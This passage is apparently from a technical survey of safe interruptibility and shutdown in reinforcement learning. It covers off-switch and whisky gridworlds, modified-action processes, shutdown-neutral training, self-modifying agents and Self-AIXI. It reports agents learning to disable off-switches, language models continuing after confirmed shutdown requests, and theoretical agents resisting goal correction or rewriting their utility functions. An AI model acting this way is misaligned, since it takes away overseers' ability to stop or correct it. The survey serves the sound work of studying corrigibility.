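The theorem describes what happens after unlimited experience in a small world with a table of values. It gives no figure for how biased an agent might be after a million steps. It also doesn't cover policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether these methods could easily be made safe in the same way.

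Richard Möhn tested what happens in practice using CartPole, a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left and right. He trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA that also updates earlier steps, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right. He trained each learner for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes.

Both learners spent more of their time on the left when Möhn interrupted them. The average position moved from −0.056 to −0.116 with Sarsa(λ) and from −0.074 to −0.160 with Q-learning. To make the comparison fair, he left out the part of each uninterrupted episode after the cart crossed the line.

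Q-learning's larger shift doesn't contradict the theorem, because Möhn's experiment tested a different kind of interruption. His interruptions ended the episode instead of switching the agent to another policy. That makes them part of the environment, so Q-learning's values include the lost reward, just as they include the effect of the wind on the ledge. He also didn't use the schedules for ε and θ.

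In an earlier version of his notebook, Möhn made the stronger claim that interruptions noticeably influence both algorithms. He withdrew it after Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire pointed out flaws in his method. Möhn corrected the flaws, collected ten times as much data and reported that he had "ended up with more questions than answers". For example, he couldn't explain why Q-learning's distribution of positions remained stable for six million steps and then began to change again.

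El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee that applies at every step as well as in the limit. They require that interruptions leave enough exploration and that the next table of values doesn't depend on θ once we know the current table, state and action:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

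A single Q-learner and Safe Sarsa both satisfy this condition. Ordinary SARSA doesn't, because its update uses a next action that depends on θ. The condition still allows interruptions to affect which states the agent visits, so some table entries may be much better trained than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect this to matter more with neural networks, which may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

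### Several learners

The new definition was mainly meant to handle agents that learn from one another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car learns to drive fast and keep its distance. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car therefore learns to drive too close, and Adam can't brake when he needs to on a snowy road.

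Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it still learned from what happened to Adam's. Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent therefore doesn't solve the problem. The original definition isn't much help either, because each car's optimal policy depends on how the other car drives.

The problem disappears if every agent stores a value for each combination of everyone's actions. An interruption then only changes which combination occurs. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. Many systems therefore use independent learners, which each store values only for their own actions.

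El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to prove that independent Q-learners fail when interrupted. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 0 and explores at ε = 0.2. Without interruptions, it plays 0 in 90% of rounds, so playing 0 is worth 0.9 to the first agent. If interruptions force the second agent to play 1 with probability 0.9, it plays 0 in only 9% of rounds. The first agent's value for 0 falls to 0.09 and its value for 1 rises to 0.91, so it learns to play the action forced by the interruptions instead of the one its partner prefers.

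They propose sending every agent a signal when any of them has been interrupted, so that all of them discard that step. Bob's car would then learn nothing from the moments when Adam brakes.

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, deleting interrupted steps leaves the frequencies of the outcomes unchanged, because whether an interruption occurs depends on the state but not on the outcome of the step. Deleting the trips on which the robot starts to drop a box, the kind of deletion Orseau and Armstrong warned against, introduces a bias because it depends on how the trip turned out. The model may not fit a human operator who reacts to what has just gone wrong.

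### Agents that reason about the switch

A table of action values contains no information about operators or buttons, but an agent that can plan might work out that someone will switch it off before it has ever been interrupted. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines the property as a requirement that an interrupted agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions", and describes it as a subproblem of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their creators correct them. MIRI also calls it one piece of corrigibility, and distinguishes it from making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals.

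One reply is that Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans and still accepts interruptions. But it plans as if its policy will remain in control, because the interruptions act on its policy and don't appear in its models of the environment. If it also learned to predict its own actions, it would come to expect the interruptions, and in the two-state problem this would lead it to avoid them. A physical button raises a similar difficulty because it is part of the environment and the agent might be able to disable it, as in the off-switch gridworld discussed in the next section.

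Evidence from current language models suggests that agents can avoid interruption for reasons other than having been interrupted before. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. The highest rate for a single model in one setting was 11.7%. The models could check whether a request was genuine, but some continued even after confirming that it was, and their output gave unfinished work as the reason. That may not be the real cause. The tests didn't train the models, so they can't measure the learning bias that Orseau and Armstrong studied.

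### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

A more recent approach changes the agent's preferences, not its expectations. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers collecting ten coins in 20 steps to collecting five in 20 steps, but has no preference between any 20-step trajectory and any 50-step one. It should therefore be unwilling to spend resources to make a longer trajectory more likely.

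Thornley and colleagues' agent could predict its shutdown accurately and still have no reason to prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agent would have a reason to avoid interruptions if it expected them, so its design excludes them from the values it learns. It also resumes its work after each interruption, whereas shutdown is permanent for Thornley and colleagues' agent.

They train for neutrality with a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent plays a series of short episodes and can't tell which one it is in, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible within that length. Two measures track the result:

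Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L) log₂ Pr(L)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L) × (coins collected at length L)/(most coins possible at length L)

L is the trajectory length, and the coins are averages. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability has a neutrality of 1. If it chooses one of them 90% of the time, its neutrality is about 0.47.

Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents in small grids learned to be both useful and neutral. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. Their agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models and tested them in unfamiliar situations where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30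 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. Paying was the most likely choice on 59% and 53% of prompts before fine-tuning, and on 1% and 0% afterwards. Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence. The models still paid fairly often, which a fully neutral agent would not do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because it does as well as possible at each length. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who evades tax on the grounds that, jailed or not, they would be better off not having paid. Both treat an outcome they can influence, the length of the run or going to jail, as if it were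 fixed.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs, and in many of those cases a designer may not want it to have that influence. Thorstad replies that a longer run is sometimes better for everyone, and that the evidence for dangerous shutdown resistance is too weak to justify the loss.

Safe interruptibility can reduce reward just as much. If the forced action in the two-state problem gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, Q-learning would still assign a value of 2 to entering the second state, and the agent would keep going there for as long as the operator kept interrupting it.

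## Overridden actions, damage and self-modification

Interruption is only one reason an agent may not take the action its policy chose. A worn motor can fail to carry out a command, a safety filter can replace one action with another, and a robot can damage itself so badly that its movements become unreliable. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe all these cases with one model and work out which learners account for them.

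### A model of modified actions

The modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, the function

P_A(a | π, s)

It gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. If nothing interferes, this probability is π(a|s). Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

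Exploration noise, interruptions, damage and drunkenness all fit the model. In the table, π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in the current state.

| Cause | Probability of executing action a |
|---|---|
| Exploration noise, with k actions | (1 − ε)π(a) + ε/k |
| Interruption that takes effect with probability θ | (1 − θ)π(a) + θπ_INT(a) |
| Motor that stays still when told to turn left | 0 for turning left, π(still) + π(left) for staying still, π(a) for the rest |
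| Drunkenness that makes 90% of moves random | 0.1π(a) + 0.9 × (chance that a random move is a) |

The function can also depend on the policy as a whole. For example, a supervisor might inspect the internal activity of the agent's neural network and let the agent proceed only if nothing looks wrong. In Orseau and Armstrong's model of interruption, the chance of an interruption doesn't depend on the policy, so the model doesn't cover this case.

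### Four objectives

In an ordinary decision process, an agent can look for the best policy in several equivalent ways. Langlois and Everitt show that the equivalence breaks down once executed actions differ from chosen ones. They compare four objectives:

- **Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. It assumes that the agent will execute the best action at every later step.
- **Virtual policy value** is the objective of Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa from the previous section. It assumes that nothing will modify the agent's later choices.
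- **Empirical policy value** is the objective of Empirical Sarsa, which is ordinary SARSA. Its updates use the next action that the agent executes, so it assumes that modifications will continue as they are now.
- **Direct reward maximisation** is the objective of evolution strategies, which try out slightly different policies and move towards those with higher returns. These methods don't store action values and make no assumption about the next action. They measure what each policy earns with all the modifications in place.

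A small example separates them. Suppose a delivery robot must get to the other side of a road. It can use a footbridge, which is worth 2, or go to a crossing. At the crossing, running is worth 10, walking is worth 6 and stopping in the road is worth −20. The robot's motor is worn, and half the time that the policy picks running, the robot stops in the road instead. After exploration has faded away, and without discounting, the learners behave as follows:

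| Learner | Value of going to the crossing | Route | Choice at the crossing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Crossing | Run | −5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Crossing | Run | −5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | −5 | Footbridge | Run | 2 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Not estimated | Crossing | Walk | 6 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both predict 10 and get −5, however long they train. Each stop in the road lowers their estimate for stopping, but they update their estimate for running only when the robot actually runs.

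### On-policy learners can ignore modifications too

Langlois and Everitt show that an on-policy learner can also ignore modifications to its actions. Their example is Virtual Sarsa, which they classify as on-policy because its update samples the next action from the agent's current policy and contains no maximum. But as exploration fades, it reaches the same values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. This corrects the usual account of such results, that off-policy learners ignore modifications and on-policy learners adapt to them. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave that account of their own experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

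The proof is that the function P_A doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy value, so their solution is the optimal policy for the same world without modifications. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learning result, which covered interruptions, to any kind of override, including a supervisor's inspection of the whole policy.

Virtual Sarsa is off-policy by the same definition that makes Safe Sarsa off-policy. But the usual account still fails after this reclassification, because evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa make different choices at the crossing even though both learn from the behaviour that actually occurs. To predict what a learner will do, one has to know where its update gets the next action, if it uses one.

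As with interruptions, both learners converge only if the agent still executes every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy policy can't guarantee this if a filter always blocks an action.

### What Empirical Sarsa foresees and what it misses

Empirical Sarsa avoids the crossing because it updates the step before the crossing using the action that the robot executes at the crossing. Half the time that action is stopping in the road, so the crossing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.

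Empirical Sarsa's estimates account for modifications of the robot's later actions but not of the action it is choosing now. At the crossing, the robot compares its estimates for running, walking and stopping. The estimate for running is 10, which is based only on cases where the robot actually ran and leaves out the chance that choosing to run will lead to a stop. A robot that ends up at the crossing by accident therefore picks running, although walking would earn 11 more on average.

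Langlois and Everitt describe the difference in terms of incentives. A learner has an "adversarial state incentive" if it gains by steering towards states where modifications matter less, as the robot does when it takes the footbridge. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it gains by changing its present choice to avoid triggering the modification, as when the robot walks. Empirical Sarsa has only the first, direct reward maximisation has both, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither. In a further experiment, a supervisor could override the agent after simulating its policy. Only the evolution strategy found the policy that earned the most reward.

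The equations for Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt prove this with a single state, three actions and γ = 0.9:

- Leaving ends the episode with a reward of 2.
- Crashing ends it with −2.
- Staying pays 1 and returns the agent to the same state, but if the policy chooses to stay with probability exactly 1, the agent crashes instead.

No policy here is greedy with respect to its own values. If the policy is to leave, staying once and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should stay. If the policy is always to stay, the next choice to stay turns into a crash, so staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and the agent should leave. A mixed policy isn't greedy either, because staying is worth more than the 2 from leaving whenever the policy leaves at least some of the time, and a greedy agent would then always stay.

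Langlois and Everitt prove that Empirical Sarsa converges if a solution exists. If none exists, continued exploration can hide this. The probability that an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses to stay is always below 1, so its choice to stay never turns into a crash, and it values staying at 6.25. If the designer then switches exploration off, the agent crashes on its first move and gets −2.

### The off switch and the whisky

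Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grids to test for particular safety problems. In each grid described here, the agent loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the off-switch grid, the agent has to pass through a narrow corridor, where one cell has a 50% chance of interrupting it and holding it in place until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12. The direct route earns 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29, while the route via the button always earns 38. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they measured performance only on uninterrupted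 episodes, where the direct route is better.

The whisky-and-gold grid puts a flask of whisky on the way to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent acts mostly at random and takes far longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. Walking around the flask is both the desired behaviour and the most rewarding one.

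Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with neural networks. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. In the whisky grid, however, Rainbow drank, because its update used the value of the best next action, as if it would walk straight to the gold afterwards. When they replaced Rainbow's update with SARSA's, the agent learned to avoid the flask. They left A2C out of this test because it doesn't use ε-greedy exploration.

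The outcomes depend on details of the update. Rainbow normally adds up several actual rewards before it uses an estimate, and Leike and colleagues had to turn this off. With sums over three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, since the sums included rewards from some of its drunken moves. The researchers also had to change how Rainbow recorded an interruption. When the agent chose to move left, the interruption made it move up into a wall instead. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only when it updated its estimate for moving up rather than left.

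Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with learners that store their values in tables:

| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The desired agent would neither disable the off-switch nor drink the whisky, but every learner failed one of the two tests. A learner whose value estimates ignore modifications to its actions has no reason to disable the switch, and for the same reason it doesn't recognise that the whisky is harmful. In the off-switch grid, Virtual Sarsa's tendency to press the button rose again near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a constant step size, which made individual runs fluctuate between the two routes.

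They also made two changes to the whisky grid that affect the comparison. Staggering does less harm on their smaller grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the goal. And after the agent drank, the environment mixed random moves into whatever policy the agent supplied, whereas the original whisky raised the agent's own exploration rate. The second change matters because Virtual Sarsa draws its next action from its own policy. If the whisky had made that policy mostly random, as in the original grid, Virtual Sarsa would have included the staggering in its values and should then have avoided the whisky, as Rainbow did with the SARSA update.

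### Choosing what counts as an action

A designer can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing which action the learner records for each kind of modification. For an interruption, it should record the executed action, which leaves the interruption out of Q-learning's values. For drunkenness, it should record the action the policy chose, so that the learner treats the staggering as part of the environment.

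In Langlois and Everitt's version, when a drunk agent next to the gold chooses to go right, it goes right only 19% of the time. Its choice is carried out 10% of the time, and a random move takes it right another 9%. If Q-learning records executed actions, its estimate for going right is 49, the value of reaching the gold. The estimate also includes the other 81% of outcomes, in which the agent doesn't go right, if Q-learning records chosen actions instead. It then learns that being drunk lowers the expected return, and avoids the whisky.

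The same change turned Q-learning into the surrogate algorithm of Shani and colleagues. *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024) likewise includes the chance of failure in the transition probabilities, for an agent whose choice to stay or move succeeds only with probability q.

The designer must know in advance which modifications the agent should plan around. Langlois and Everitt also point out that a transition probability may depend on the current state and action but not on the rest of the policy, so a modification can become part of the environment only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state. If a supervisor blocks the robot from running because of how its policy behaves at a different junction, two robots with different policies could choose the same action in the same state and get different results, which no fixed set of transition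 probabilities can describe.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The whisky changes the agent's behaviour as a side effect of moving onto a cell, but an agent with access to its own program could make such changes deliberately. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy for choosing the next action. In a variant, the second part instead selects the agent's next utility function, the rule that scores what happens. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a Q-learner changes its table but not its learning rule.

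Everitt and colleagues define three ways of valuing an action:

- A **hedonistic** value function scores the future with whatever utility function the agent will have at that time.
- An **ignorant** value function scores the future with the current utility function, and assumes that the current policy will go on choosing the actions.
- A **realistic** value function also uses the current utility function, but it assumes that the newly selected policy will choose the actions.

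Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that γ = 0.9, that the program earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares, and that rewriting itself doesn't affect the first step:

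| Value function | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because no other action can score higher than 10. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goal because it assumes that it will play equally well either way, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goal unchanged because it would win fewer games if it no longer aimed to win.

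Drinking the whisky is a change of policy in this sense. An agent with the ignorant value function makes the same mistake as Q-learning and leaves the changed behaviour out of its forecast. The realistic agent, like Empirical Sarsa, includes that behaviour and walks around the flask. The hedonistic value function has no counterpart among the four objectives because they all keep the reward function fixed.

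Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent won't alter its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement and prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. The proof assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. An agent that had to find out by trying might damage itself first, much as SARSA has to fall off the ledge to learn about it.

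Accurate foresight also has drawbacks for the designer. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction of a badly specified utility function, because its future self would pursue a different goal after the change. If the agent is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it may prefer to stop learning. It may also stop itself from exploring. In the ledge example, an agent that knew the rewards and could set its own ε to 0 would do so, cross the ledge and earn 10.

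### The training of language-model agents

Developers often train language models with policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy directly. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that these methods raise or lower the probabilities of the actions a model has taken in order to maximise expected return. *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) classifies them as on-policy, like SARSA. But this label doesn't determine how a learner responds to modified actions, as Virtual Sarsa shows.

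In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models on some of Leike and colleagues' grids using a current method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs the model several times from the same starting point and compares the total rewards. It makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. It has no learned value function, so no update depends on an estimate of the next action's value.

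Suppose GRPO compared four runs in the off-switch grid. Two take the direct route, and one of these earns 42 while the other is interrupted and earns −100. The remaining two press the button and earn 38 each. The average is 4.5, so the direct runs are 37.5 above and 104.5 below average, and each button run is 33.5 above. On balance, this update favours pressing the button.

This makes GRPO most similar to direct reward maximisation, though the comparison is inferred from how the method works. It should hold when an override happens outside the model. If a filter blocks a command, for example, the training record would typically still contain the command the model wrote, followed by an error message. The block is then part of the environment, and any reduction in reward it causes counts towards the total.

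The comparison may fail if something replaces the model's output before training records it. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A modification made the agent more likely to execute whichever actions its policy made less likely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action with reward −1 and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54.

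Langlois and Everitt conclude that REINFORCE behaves differently from all four objectives and leave a precise account to later work. The difference probably arises because each time the agent executed the worst action, REINFORCE lowered that action's probability in the policy, which made the modification select it even more often.

The most direct evidence on policy gradients and off switches is still the 2017 result in which A2C pressed the button. Çağatan and Zhao only tested four existing models on the off-switch and whisky grids, and did not train their own models on either. Qwen3-235B-Thinking left the switch alone and scored 41.27 on the safety measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. All four models scored well in the whisky grid. However, GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, more than the 44 that Gallego gives for the route around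 the flask, so it may have drunk the whisky in some runs and still reached the gold.

GRPO training aims to maximise reward directly. In the grids where Çağatan and Zhao used it, it usually raised the reward but didn't always find the best policy. On an island, most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode quickly lost fewer points than wandering around.

Gallego tested a different kind of learning, in which a language model reviews its attempts and rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed only its rewards, it pressed the button and avoided the whisky, as a reward maximiser would. However, it also pressed the button without any review, so the learning can't explain that choice. Gemini 3 Flash avoided the whisky too, but didn't press the button. Each result comes from only three repetitions.

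In another condition, the model also received a one-bit warning whenever it did something dangerous, including pressing the button or drinking the whisky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then avoided both in all three repetitions. It could do so without treating interruption and drunkenness differently in its forecasts, because the warning's designer had already classed both actions as dangerous.

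## Agents that learn an explicit model of themselves

An agent could learn a self-model, an explicit probability distribution over its own future actions, by observing what it does. The main theoretical example is Self-AIXI, a variant of the older idealised agent AIXI. None of the learners described so far forecasts its own actions. SARSA's values reflect the agent's habits but don't record what those habits are, and the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe knows in advance which policy it will follow.

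### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. As AIXI gains experience, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted that experience best. It then plans over an unlimited future, assuming that it will act optimally at every later step. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard for other agents.

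Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this planning with self-prediction. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of environments, written ξ, and adds a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ. Each policy in ζ is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves. When the agent takes action a after a history h, Bayes' rule updates the weight of every policy π:

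new weight = old weight × π(a|h)/ζ(a|h)

A policy therefore gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did. The two agents value an action as follows:

AIXI: Q\*(h,a) = Σₑ ξ(e|h,a) [r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(hae,a′)]

Self-AIXI: Q^ζ(h,a) = Σₑ ξ(e|h,a) [r + γ Σₐ′ ζ(a′|hae) Q^ζ(hae,a′)]

Here e is what the agent perceives next, including the reward r, and hae is the history with a and e added. Each agent picks the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula takes the maximum over its next actions, as Q-learning does, while Self-AIXI's takes an average, as Expected SARSA does. Catt and colleagues describe Self-AIXI's values as on-policy.

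Unlike SARSA, Self-AIXI relies on a forecast of its next action. The forecast can be wrong, but it can also include changes in behaviour. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this kind of self-model can learn to predict the agent's future improvements. If an agent has finished 50%, then 60%, then 70% of its projects, a self-model that contains the right hypothesis can predict 80% next. SARSA's values describe the agent's current policy, so they reflect an improvement only after it happens.

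The practical motive for self-prediction is to save computation. An agent that plans from scratch at every step discards the work it did at the previous step. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this waste by training a network to predict the moves their search will choose. Catt and colleagues also compared rough, computable versions of the two agents in five small environments. The self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

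A self-model also affects how an agent responds to interruptions. If an operator sometimes forces the agent's actions and the agent records them as its own, its self-model ζ will learn to predict the forced actions. Self-AIXI could then learn to avoid the places where they occur, as SARSA does.

### Self-fulfilling pessimism

Suppose an agent can invest in a project at a cost of 1. If it later finishes the project, it receives 3, and if it abandons the project, it receives nothing more. Declining to invest is worth 0, and there is no discounting. AIXI assumes that it will finish, so it values investing at 3 − 1 = 2. Self-AIXI uses its predicted probability of finishing, q:

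value of investing = 3q − 1

It therefore invests only if q is greater than 1/3.

Suppose the agent's self-model contains two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the agent is a "finisher" that completes 90% of the projects it starts, and under the second, it is a "quitter" that completes 20%. Its estimated probability of finishing, q, is then 0.55, and investing is worth 0.65, so it invests. When it later has to choose, finishing is worth 3 and quitting is worth 0, so it finishes. This raises the weight on the finisher hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.82, and q for the next project rises to 0.77.

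Now suppose the finisher hypothesis starts with a weight of only 1/7. Then q is 0.3, investing is worth −0.1 and the agent declines. If both hypotheses assign the same probability to declining, their weights don't change, so the agent makes the same choice next time and never learns that it would have finished every project.

The agent in this example knows the project's penalties and rewards exactly and is mistaken only about its own behaviour. Its forecast that it will get no reward from projects comes true, even though it is wrong that it would abandon this one. In the philosophical case of Professor Procrastinate, covered in the next section, the similar forecast that the professor would not finish the work is accurate.

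SARSA can get stuck in a similar way, as the ledge agent did when its exploration stopped abruptly. But that agent's low estimate for the ledge was accurate when formed, whereas Self-AIXI's pessimism can come entirely from its starting weights.

A little planning would solve this problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that maximize over their next few choices and use the self-model only for later ones. An agent that looks one choice further than Self-AIXI would calculate that finishing yields 3, value investing at 2 and invest whatever q is. But if the project had another stage between investing and finishing, the agent would again rely on the self-model to predict whether it would finish. With q = 0.3, it would value investing at −0.1 and decline.

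### The original convergence claim

Catt and colleagues claimed that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it gains experience. Their argument starts from the assumption that the policies in ζ include the one that Self-AIXI follows. The self-model then learns to predict the agent's actions. Once it predicts them well, picking the best action brings hardly any improvement over the prediction, because the prediction already includes that choice. The one-step gap

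maxₐ Q^ζ(h,a) − Σₐ ζ(a|h) Q^ζ(h,a)

therefore shrinks towards zero. If no change to a single action can improve a policy in any situation, the policy is optimal.

The agent's experience is limited to the situations it reaches. Once the pessimistic investor has learned to predict its own refusals, its one-step gap at the investing decision is zero. The gap at the finishing decision is 2.1, because the self-model predicts an average of 0.9 where the agent could get 3, but the agent never reaches that decision.

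Catt and colleagues excluded such cases with a further assumption. Write Δ for the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value after its next step. On average over the agent's histories, they require

Δ after the worst possible action ≤ (1 + α) × Δ after the agent's own action, with 1 + α < 1/γ

With γ = 0.9, the condition requires the shortfall after the worst action to be at most about 11% larger than the shortfall after the agent's own action. In the investment example, the predicted shortfall is 2.1 after investing and 0 after declining, so the condition fails. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets the condition "sensible off-policy". They conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic cases.

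Later work sometimes repeats the claim without examining the assumptions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's performance "under suitable conditions". In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that gaps remain in the proof. They call the off-policy condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. They also note that Catt and colleagues assumed that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy without constructing a set of policies for which this is true.

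### Hypotheses that include the agent itself

The assumption that ζ includes the agent's own policy is a case of the grain-of-truth condition from game theory. An agent meets this condition if it gives the true hypothesis a positive weight, however small. For a self-model, the true hypothesis is an accurate description of the agent itself.

The investor's two hypotheses don't meet the condition. The agent always finishes what it starts, but under the finisher hypothesis it finishes only 90% of the time, so q can't exceed 0.9. If the investor added a third hypothesis, that the agent always finishes, q would approach 1 as the agent completed more projects.

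If the condition holds, the predictions converge to the truth along the history the agent actually experiences. The starting weight has only a mild effect on how long this takes, because the bound on total prediction error grows with the logarithm of 1/weight. For example, the bound for a true hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a million is twice the bound for one that starts with a weight of one in a thousand.

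It is hard to guarantee that a self-model includes the agent's own policy, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on the mixture ζ. Adding that policy to ζ changes the mixture, which may change the agent's choices, so the added policy may no longer describe the agent. The same circularity arises in game theory when each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the other players' strategies.

Wyeth and colleagues resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another and about themselves. Each query specifies a program, its input, a possible output and a threshold p, and the oracle answers whether the program gives that output with a probability above p. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

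The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output "yes" with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs "yes" with probability exactly one half, the threshold at which the oracle may give either answer.

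An agent can use such questions to predict itself without running its own program. Each question halves the range in which the probability of an action can lie, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about 0.001. Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a computer can produce a series of guesses that approach the right values but can't determine how close each guess is.

Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to prove that some sets of policies include Self-AIXI's own policy, provided Self-AIXI can choose at random between equally good actions. One theorem applies when a computer can estimate the predictions of ξ to any desired precision. In the other, the environments can use the same oracle as the policies, which allows a richer set of environments. Self-AIXI can therefore have consistent beliefs about itself, but the theorems don't establish that it learns to act like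 AIXI.

### Causal and evidential self-prediction

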